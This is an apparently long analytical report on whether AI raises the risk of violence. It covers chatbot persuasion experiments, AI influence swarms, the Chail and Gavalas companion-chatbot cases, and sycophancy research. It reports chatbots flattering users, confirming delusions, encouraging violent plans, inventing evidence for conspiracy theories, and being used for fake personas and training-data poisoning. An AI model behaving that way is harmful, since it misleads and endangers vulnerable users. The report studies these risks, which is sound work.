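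The hate crime studies provide a better test because they count attacks in whole populations, and the outages in Germany could have produced evidence against the claim. Researchers could make similar comparisons more often if they knew when platforms changed their ranking. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't publicly register these changes and that the exact timing of most of Meta's emergency measures is still unknown. If a platform introduced a new ranking system in randomly chosen regions first and published the dates, researchers could compare police records of attacks between regions.

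Researchers could also start with known attackers and compare their feeds before the attack with those of similar users who committed no violence. This would take hundreds of cases rather than tens of millions of participants. But people who already want violence tend to seek out violent material, so researchers would need to know which posts the algorithm suggested and which came from the attacker's own searches and follows. Platforms hold those records, and sharing them would raise privacy problems.

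Better survey questions might help with more common harms. *What can we learn from the first studies*, a Tech Policy Press article, recommends asking about specific experiences with content, because these sometimes change when general attitudes don't. In one study, a month away from Facebook changed the experiences people reported but not their attitudes towards others. For example, researchers could ask how often users had seen a call to attack someone, which would measure exposure even if it couldn't identify the few who might act on it.

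*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), published by the New York University research centre CSMaP, describes a commentary by two of the centre's members, Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen. Researchers generally need a platform's cooperation to run real-world experiments on its features, and platforms rarely give it. A browser extension lets researchers work without that cooperation, but only with the few people willing to install it. Bagchi and colleagues hope that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act will give researchers better access to data, if governments enforce them properly. Meanwhile, access has worsened in some respects. As of September 2024, Facebook had not updated the dataset Bagchi and colleagues used since 2022.

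## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots, and the prospect of AI swarms

A chatbot writes for one person and can answer that person's own reasons and doubts for as long as the conversation lasts, whereas a social media feed selects from posts that people have written for a wide audience. Canvassers and missionaries also respond to people individually, but each of them can talk to only so many people in a day. One operator can run thousands of chatbot conversations at once for little money.

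In experiments, conversations with chatbots changed opinions more than written messages or expert human persuaders did, although most of the change faded within months. The experiments measured views on public policy, belief in conspiracy theories and small donations to charity, which are all very different from wanting to cause mass harm.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive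 conversation.

Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from length rather than dialogue, because a nine-minute conversation can include many more arguments.

Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training moved opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the original training would add only about 1.6 points.

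They also did their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, but the predictor was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so a small group couldn't easily repeat the method from scratch.

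The model's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. Of eight strategies, telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the general instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

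Personalisation added only about 0.4 points. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting personal data. It doesn't show that answering someone's own reasons is useless, because participants could state those reasons in any conversation, whether or not it was personalised.

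The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised information. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to make many claims runs short of true ones.

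### Against debaters and canvassers

A later study from largely the same team, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026), compared AI with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

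The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group of people changed opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much more AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
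|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, reread their own conversations and see what it would have written. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. It lost its lead over them only when the researchers limited it to roughly a person's length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 at once. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much argument it produces, as the earlier experiments had suggested, and not from any special insight into people.

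Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though participants had at most £1 to give up.

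The effects shrank with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the first. Most people in the study had only a few conversations, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the effects would also fade in someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

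### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Persuasion can also weaken a motive for violence. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell, and the effect was still there two months later.

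The method also seems to work just after an act of violence, when rumours might provoke revenge. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments with 472 Americans in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and with 1,042 in the days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to a chatbot that challenged those views weakened them more than reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else.

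The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version, with safeguards, produced almost the same results and hardly ever refused.

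One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The standard GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power" and ended the conversation 99 per cent confident. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent. On average, corrections in the first experiment also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

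The researchers gave every misled participant this correction straight away, as research ethics required, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Outside a laboratory, a correction would first have to reach people who may not want it.

Simply telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against conspiracy theories stayed about as effective. Some effect remained because a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context, much as the vaccine headlines on Facebook did.

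Newer models differed widely when the researchers asked them to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that largely refuses this work, but most of the models tested did not refuse, so an operator can choose a willing one.

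The conversations also changed people's beliefs more easily than their willingness to spread them. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a conspiracy theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public, where spreading something false can hurt their reputation.

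### How an AI swarm would work, and how much of it exists

In each of these experiments, one chatbot talked with one person, who had agreed to the conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what many AI agents could do together without anyone's consent. These agents would remember past exchanges, vary what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2026, and Nick Bostrom is one of its 22 authors.

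The argument begins with AI's ability to maintain persistent identities. Older networks of automated accounts repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule, and platforms could find them because independent people rarely behave so alike. An AI-run account can have its own voice, history and habits, and such accounts already exist. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Anthropic had discovered a commercial operation that used Claude to run 100 political personas on Facebook and X, and whose operators valued long-lasting accounts over viral posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who posed as Americans and wrote plans for building trustworthy personas with ordinary daily lives.

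The agents would then infiltrate communities by mapping who talks to whom, joining important groups and adopting their language. There is some evidence of contact with real people. The 100 personas engaged with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations with voters. But this contact falls far short of infiltration, and nobody has documented a community that AI agents joined and then changed.

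Once inside, the agents could fake agreement. People reasonably treat several independent opinions as better evidence than one, and a swarm exploits this by making a single operator look like many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a rumour a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that a neighbour is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. Each independent neighbour who repeats it doubles the odds, so five of them raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9, or 78 per cent. If one person controls all five accounts, they should count as one voice at most, which gives odds of 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. A listener who wrongly believes the accounts are independent can therefore reason correctly and still end up far too confident.

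Operators have certainly tried this. The Chinese operators planned to have their accounts interact with one another so that support would look spontaneous. But most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and it saw no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts. The large-scale false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear is still a forecast.

Polluting training data would work more slowly. If agents fill the web with invented discussion, developers may collect it as training text, and later chatbots could repeat it to people who never saw the original. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, which suggests that it is aimed at the software that gathers text for AI models. A newer paper by Schroeder and other colleagues cites research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and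 showed that extra training on such text made open-weight models more favourable to China's leaders. It is not known whether a swarm's output has changed a widely used chatbot.

That newer paper is also the best guide to how far the whole idea has come. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026, write that there is "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of capability:

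1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct many AI-assisted personas with separate identities.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets and coordinate with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Documented campaigns mostly belong to the first two levels. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. There are early signs of the third level. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents without direct human control can reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting such campaigns, mentions real bot networks powered by language models and a simulated one that made existing detectors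 less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues call the fourth level speculative.

The public record probably misses some operations. OpenAI and Anthropic can see only what people do with their own models, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy favours open-weight models that operators run themselves. The companies also have their own interests, since one of the Chinese campaigns attacked OpenAI. But a campaign that changed many people's minds would be harder to miss than one that nobody read.

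Swarms could help small groups most by replacing labour, such as the work of the hundreds of staff behind the propaganda in Myanmar. The Chinese operators, however, appear to have worked for state clients or in the state's interest. Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones, because people still supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. People are especially necessary in many African languages, which models handle poorly. This gives speakers of those languages only partial protection, because software that looks for hate speech or coordinated accounts has the same weakness.

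Friendly bots might counter hostile ones, but researchers disagree about which side would have the advantage. Schroeder and colleagues expect it to be the manipulators, because outrage spreads well online and honest operators can't use deception. Costello and colleagues think it may be the side arguing against conspiracy theories, which had a much larger effect on what people would share. Pennycook and Rand co-wrote both papers. The sharing experiment supports the more hopeful view, but it involved private conversations with people who had no stake in the outcome, whereas a swarm would target groups with shared enemies.

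A swarm might also do harm if it is discovered. If people learn that many of the accounts they encounter are fake, they may trust genuine ones less, which some operators might welcome. That distrust could weaken the response to an attack even if the swarm persuaded nobody.

### From a changed opinion to violence

AI's ability to move opinions by 13 points may not extend to moving people to violence. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which change attitudes best, were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the conspiracy experiments, people who came to believe a theory were still reluctant to post about it, even though posting is far easier than attacking anyone.

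The mast fires allow a rough estimate of how much violence such persuasion could cause. In the first conspiracy experiment, 7 per cent of people moved at least 40 points towards the theory. If a million people had the same conversation, 70,000 would move that far. If they all became as convinced as the firm believers in the 5G claim, and one arson attack followed for every 3,000 of them, as in Britain, there would be about 23 fires. Roughly a seventh of AI's effect on policy opinions survived for months. If the same proportion of the 70,000 stayed convinced, there would be about three fires.

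These figures are probably too high for most conspiracy theories, because few theories offer a target as easy to find and burn as a phone mast, and the 5G believers were also living through a frightening pandemic. Getting from a persuasive chatbot to a mass killing would require further steps that no experiment has measured, and fewer people would take each successive step.

### Why media effects are usually small, and who might be an exception

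Many researchers have concluded that media messages seldom change people much, because people pay little attention to most of what they see, already hold opinions, and rely on those around them to interpret the news. In 1955 the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to well-connected people and from them to everyone else. The theory of limited media effects would predict the weak results of the Facebook experiments, and it also fits the results of Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to that campaign, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

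AI persuasion faces the same limits. Participants in the 2026 policy experiments were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that for mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation depended on human labour, which limited how quickly it could try new approaches. AI removes that limit, but people still have limited time to read.

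Recruiting people to violence is even harder because it usually depends on social ties, as the bonds within Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle and the group attacks in Russia suggest. The chatbots in these experiments were strangers, and a stranger, however persuasive, offers neither companions nor a shared past. Messages from people we know can also be unusually effective.

These arguments are convincing against the idea that AI will turn whole populations towards violence, but they are weaker against the threat model, in which a rare outcome needs only a few people. Most people have little attention to spare, but a lonely person with a grievance may choose to talk to a chatbot for hours. A swarm might also pose as a circle of friends who all share the same hatred. These simulated friends could encourage someone and perhaps give advice, though they couldn't help physically or be there in person.

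The two-step flow could even help a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues point out that only 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, but that these users include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders. If a false story fools them, they can spread it to people who are offline by radio or word of mouth, and by then any clue that a machine wrote it may have disappeared.

Costello and colleagues provide a little evidence about who is easiest to persuade. In their four experiments combined, people who were argued into a theory ended up believing it more than people who were argued out of it, by 39.1 points among the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and 17.5 points among the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable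 difference. The result for frequent users is mildly reassuring, since they are the people most exposed to chatbots. But the researchers recruited people who were unsure about a theory, not people already committed to one, and didn't seek out those who were angry or unwell.

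## Cases in which a chatbot is said to have encouraged violence

Some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day and regard it as a partner, whereas volunteers in the persuasion experiments talked to one for a few minutes about policy or a conspiracy theory. Two court cases concern such men. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after confiding in a chatbot companion. Jonathan Gavalas died in 2025, and his father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini had sent his son to stage a deadly attack near Miami's airport.

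Neither man injured anyone else, so the cases fall far short of mass harm, but they are evidence about motivation. The main difference is that Chail wanted to kill before he had ever used the chatbot, whereas Gavalas, if the allegations are true, got the idea from it.

### Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas morning 2021, Chail, who was 19, walked through the private part of the castle grounds in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow. He told the police officer who stopped him that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to having an offensive weapon and to making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes the history in detail because the sentence depended on how ill Chail had been, and when.

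Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under a British officer fired on an unarmed Indian crowd. He formed his plan in early 2021 and applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. He also looked for a gun on the dark web. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and did not join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December.

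He named his companion Sarai. Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) reported for BBC News that he chatted with it almost every night and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, an average of over 200 a day. On 5 December he told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

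It also discouraged him from dying. When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die the next day, yet agreed that they would be united in death. Its replies about his plan were inconsistent, and it seems to have fitted each one to whatever he had just written.

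Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this, so the conversations seem to have helped end the attempt, although they may also have strengthened Chail's resolve earlier. But Chail's accounts of other matters varied, and he had an obvious interest in saying he had changed his mind.

Three psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's state of mind. The two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality. The prosecution's expert, Professor Blackwood, thought he was a lonely, naive and depressed young man who knew he was talking to software. One exchange supports Blackwood's view. On 18 December, Chail suggested that the chatbot loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through",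 although the next day it told him their love was real.

The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that the psychosis had begun no earlier than September. He also accepted that Chail was depressed and autistic. Chail had described seeing and hearing "angels" since childhood, and he came to believe that one of them was speaking to him through the app.

Hilliard did not find that the chatbot had caused the crime. He recorded the view of Dr Brown, a Broadmoor psychiatrist, that Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Blackwood, who disagreed with Brown about the psychosis, also thought the chatbot might have reinforced Chail's intentions. But the judge said the idea of killing the Queen was "not itself a product of mental illness" and had come first. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and five more on licence.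 Chail would start his sentence in hospital and move to prison once his treatment allowed it.

According to Gizmodo, prosecutors claimed that Chail had not decided to act until he told Sarai about his thoughts. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's dates, which show that Chail bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined the app. The chatbot therefore can't have given him the wish to kill, but it may have strengthened his resolve, the other part of motivation. He told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai after death had been "quite a big motivating factor".

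### What Gavalas's father alleges

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google the following March. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that, according to the family's lawyer, Gavalas had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce. Most of what is publicly known about the conversations comes from the complaint, and the father's side chose which parts to quote.

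According to the complaint, as summarised in HNGN's *Florida Father Sues Google* (2026), Gavalas had no documented history of mental illness and began using Gemini that August for shopping, travel and writing. Within weeks it was addressing him as a lover. When he asked whether they were role-playing, it allegedly called his doubt a "classic dissociation response". It allegedly told him that federal agents were tracking him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. When he sent it a photograph of a car's number plate, it allegedly responded as if it had looked the number up in a database.

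According to the complaint, on 29 September he put on tactical gear, took knives from his kitchen and drove for over an hour and a half to a storage site near Miami's airport. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, the supposed body of his "AI wife", and to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. When no truck came, Gemini allegedly blamed government surveillance and gave him new objectives. Over the next few days, it allegedly presented death as a way for the two of them to be together.

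The family's lawyers claim that only luck prevented dozens of deaths. That seems overstated, since Gavalas had knives and was waiting for a truck that did not exist. The driver of a similar truck might have been in danger, but the invented story that supposedly gave Gavalas a motive also made his mission nearly impossible.

Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. The company said the chatbot had told Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but that AI models "are not perfect" (CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*). This doesn't contradict the complaint, because a chatbot can give a hotline number and then return to the story. Chail's companion similarly said it was a robot and then said it loved him.

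The two sides may also disagree about what Google knew. The complaint cites 38 "sensitive query" flags on the account and alleges that nobody at the company reviewed the exchanges. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, was more cautious, telling O'Brien it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations had reached human reviewers.

In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the claims are about what the chatbot wrote rather than how Google designed it, and that such claims have consistently failed under product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). Free-speech defences can fail at this stage, as in another case where a federal judge ruled that Google and the start-up Character.AI had to face a mother's lawsuit over her 14-year-old son's suicide because they had not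 yet shown that the Constitution protected them (Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025)). A ruling in Google's favour on these grounds would not settle whether Gemini gave Gavalas the idea of an attack.

Edelson also represents the heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83 when her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in 2025. The heirs allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

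### How a conversation could turn into a delusion

The proposed explanation begins with sycophancy, which comes partly from training. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their own views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

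Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In a common design, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where r is each reply's score. If people choose the agreeable reply 55 per cent of the time, it scores only 0.2 higher. But a chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring reply would agree every time, not 55 per cent of the time. Developers limit how far this training can change a model, so the real shift is smaller.

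OpenAI made this sort of mistake in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

In a long conversation, a chatbot's earlier replies add to the problem because it produces each new reply from the text so far, including any story it has already accepted. Role-play makes this worse because many users want the chatbot to stay in character, and the text may not show when a user has stopped treating the story as fiction. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google designed Gemini to "never break character".

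A chatbot with memory can continue the same story from one conversation to the next. Tech Times' *Google's Gemini AI Sued After Family Claims Chatbot Pushed Man Toward Suicide* (2026) describes the family's claim that persistent memory and a voice that responded to emotional cues deepened the man's attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI wrote in its account of GPT-4o that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

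An isolated person has fewer people around who might object. Chail's twin sister had left for university and his grandmother had died. He wrote that he was lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. Gavalas's chatbot allegedly told him to distrust his father, with whom he worked.

The result is a loop in which the user states a belief, the chatbot confirms it, and the user returns with a stronger version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user becomes 4 points more certain of a belief on a 100-point scale, and that each confirmation adds a fixed fraction *g* of the previous rise. The total rise is 4 / (1 − *g*), which is 8 points if *g* is 0.5 and 40 points if *g* is 0.9. A sceptical friend lowers *g*, while flattery and memory raise it. When *g* is already high, a small change in the chatbot or the user's life can greatly change the total rise.

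This can happen to users who are neither ill nor foolish. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Kartik Chandra and colleagues modelled a perfectly rational user and found that sycophancy could still lead that user to a confident false belief. The risk remained when the chatbot stated only truths, and when the user knew it might be sycophantic. The mathematical model shows that such spirals are possible but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

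### Measurements of sycophancy and delusion

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery. The experiments assigned replies at random, so they are good evidence that sycophancy strengthens conviction, but the conflicts they studied were ordinary.

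*The Psychogenic Machine* (Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios in which a simulated user becomes steadily more deluded. The models suggested help or otherwise intervened in only about a third of the turns that called for it, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never intervened. They performed worse when the simulated user only hinted at the delusion, as a real user often would.

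*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. This fits the proposed loop, but romance could make conversations longer as well as result from their length. The 19 people also came forward because of harm, so they can't represent users in general.

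*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, classified about 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude. Roughly 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a story of persecution. The study measured potential for harm and did not track what users did afterwards.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on psychosis and mania. It estimates that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to either. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. The company warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the numbers considerably.

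The figure of 560,000 users isn't evidence that chatbots are making people psychotic on a large scale. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia. At that rate, about 2.7 million of 800 million users would have it even if ChatGPT had no effect. The comparison is loose, since most people with schizophrenia aren't in crisis in any given week, and some may not use chatbots.

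### Which came first

Chail clearly had the intent before the chatbot was involved. Gavalas's case is harder to judge. A person can have no documented history of mental illness because nobody examined him, and a divorce or the start of an illness might have produced some delusion without Gemini. But an illness doesn't determine what a delusion is about, or whether it involves a weapon and an address. If Gemini introduced the truck and the storage facility, it did more than reflect his thoughts.

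Chatbots have so many users that some attackers will have used one by coincidence. If 1 in 10,000 of the 560,000 people attacked someone in a year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, there would be 56 attacks, and investigators might find disturbing transcripts after many of them. A short list of such cases therefore can't establish that chatbots raise the rate of violence.

Plaintiffs and reporters also select the most damaging cases and, within them, the most damaging passages. A family has no reason to sue over a chatbot that talked someone out of an attack, and reporters would rarely hear of it. Chail's case is unusual because the court record includes replies that discouraged him as well as ones that encouraged him. Selection can also hide harm, since some conversations never come to light and some families can't afford to sue.

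Sycophantic replies make people more certain of what they already think, and some chatbots confirm delusions when they should challenge them. Chatbots have therefore probably strengthened the resolve of a few people who were already close to violence. The claim that a chatbot can create violent intent in someone who had none rests mostly on allegations like those in the Gavalas case.

Anger at AI can also motivate violence without any encouragement from a chatbot, for example in someone who blames AI companies for a lost job or a threat to humanity.

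### How to tell whether a chatbot causes intent

Complete, dated logs would be the most useful evidence in any individual case. They would show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a weapon, a target or an enemy, and whether the user objected. Investigators would also need evidence from outside the conversation, such as searches, purchases and diaries. Hilliard could conclude that Chail's intent predated the app because Chail had already ordered a crossbow and applied for a series of jobs. In the Gavalas case, the equivalent evidence would be anything he wrote or searched for about federal agents, robots or the airport before Gemini mentioned them.

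Researchers could also run a user's messages through the same model many times, and through other models. If nearly every run encouraged the plan, the model's general behaviour would be at fault. If only one run in a thousand did, the user might have been very unlucky, or might have kept pressing until the model encouraged the plan. These tests would show how the model tends to respond, but not what the person would have done after a different reply.

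For that, researchers need to compare groups of people. Developers often test a new version on randomly chosen users, so they could compare users of a more sycophantic model with users of a less sycophantic one. Violence is too rare to measure this way, but signs of psychosis are less rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.077 per cent in the share of users showing such signs, a test would need about 2.4 million users in each group, a small part of ChatGPT's audience.

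Counting signs of psychosis only in conversations could mislead researchers, because people may confide more in a chatbot that agrees with them. Hospital admissions or calls to crisis services would be better measures, though linking them to users' accounts would require consent and strict privacy protection. Giving people a model that developers expect to harm them would be wrong, but researchers could test changes meant to protect users, such as a version that ends a role-play when the user seems to believe it is real. If fewer users then reached a crisis, the earlier version had been causing some of the harm.

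## Lone attackers who used chatbots to plan, and the safeguards they met

Chail and Gavalas both treated a chatbot as a partner. Other attackers have used one mainly for planning, asking it about weapons, targets and earlier attacks, so their cases are evidence about whether chatbots give attackers knowledge as well as motivation. They also show how AI companies' safeguards performed. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT, but it didn't tell the police. She killed eight people the following February.

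None of the attacks described here came near mass harm. The deadliest, a car bomb in Delhi, killed about a dozen people.

### Counting the cases

According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), a July 2026 report by Tech Against Terrorism identifies 30 cases in which AI assisted a terrorist plot, with more than 70 deaths in all. Tech Against Terrorism is a British non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet.

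The cases range from the Delhi bomb, which exploded near the Red Fort in November 2025 and killed at least a dozen people, to a stabbing at a Finnish school (Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*). Any count of such cases depends heavily on how they are defined and what evidence is required. A school shooting with no political aim may not qualify as terrorism, and a bomb built by an organised cell isn't the work of a lone attacker. Researchers might also disagree about whether a police statement is enough to show that an attacker used AI, or whether they need to see the chat logs.

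The death toll includes everyone killed in attacks where AI played some part, even if the attacker would have killed as many people without it. It therefore doesn't measure how many people died because of AI.

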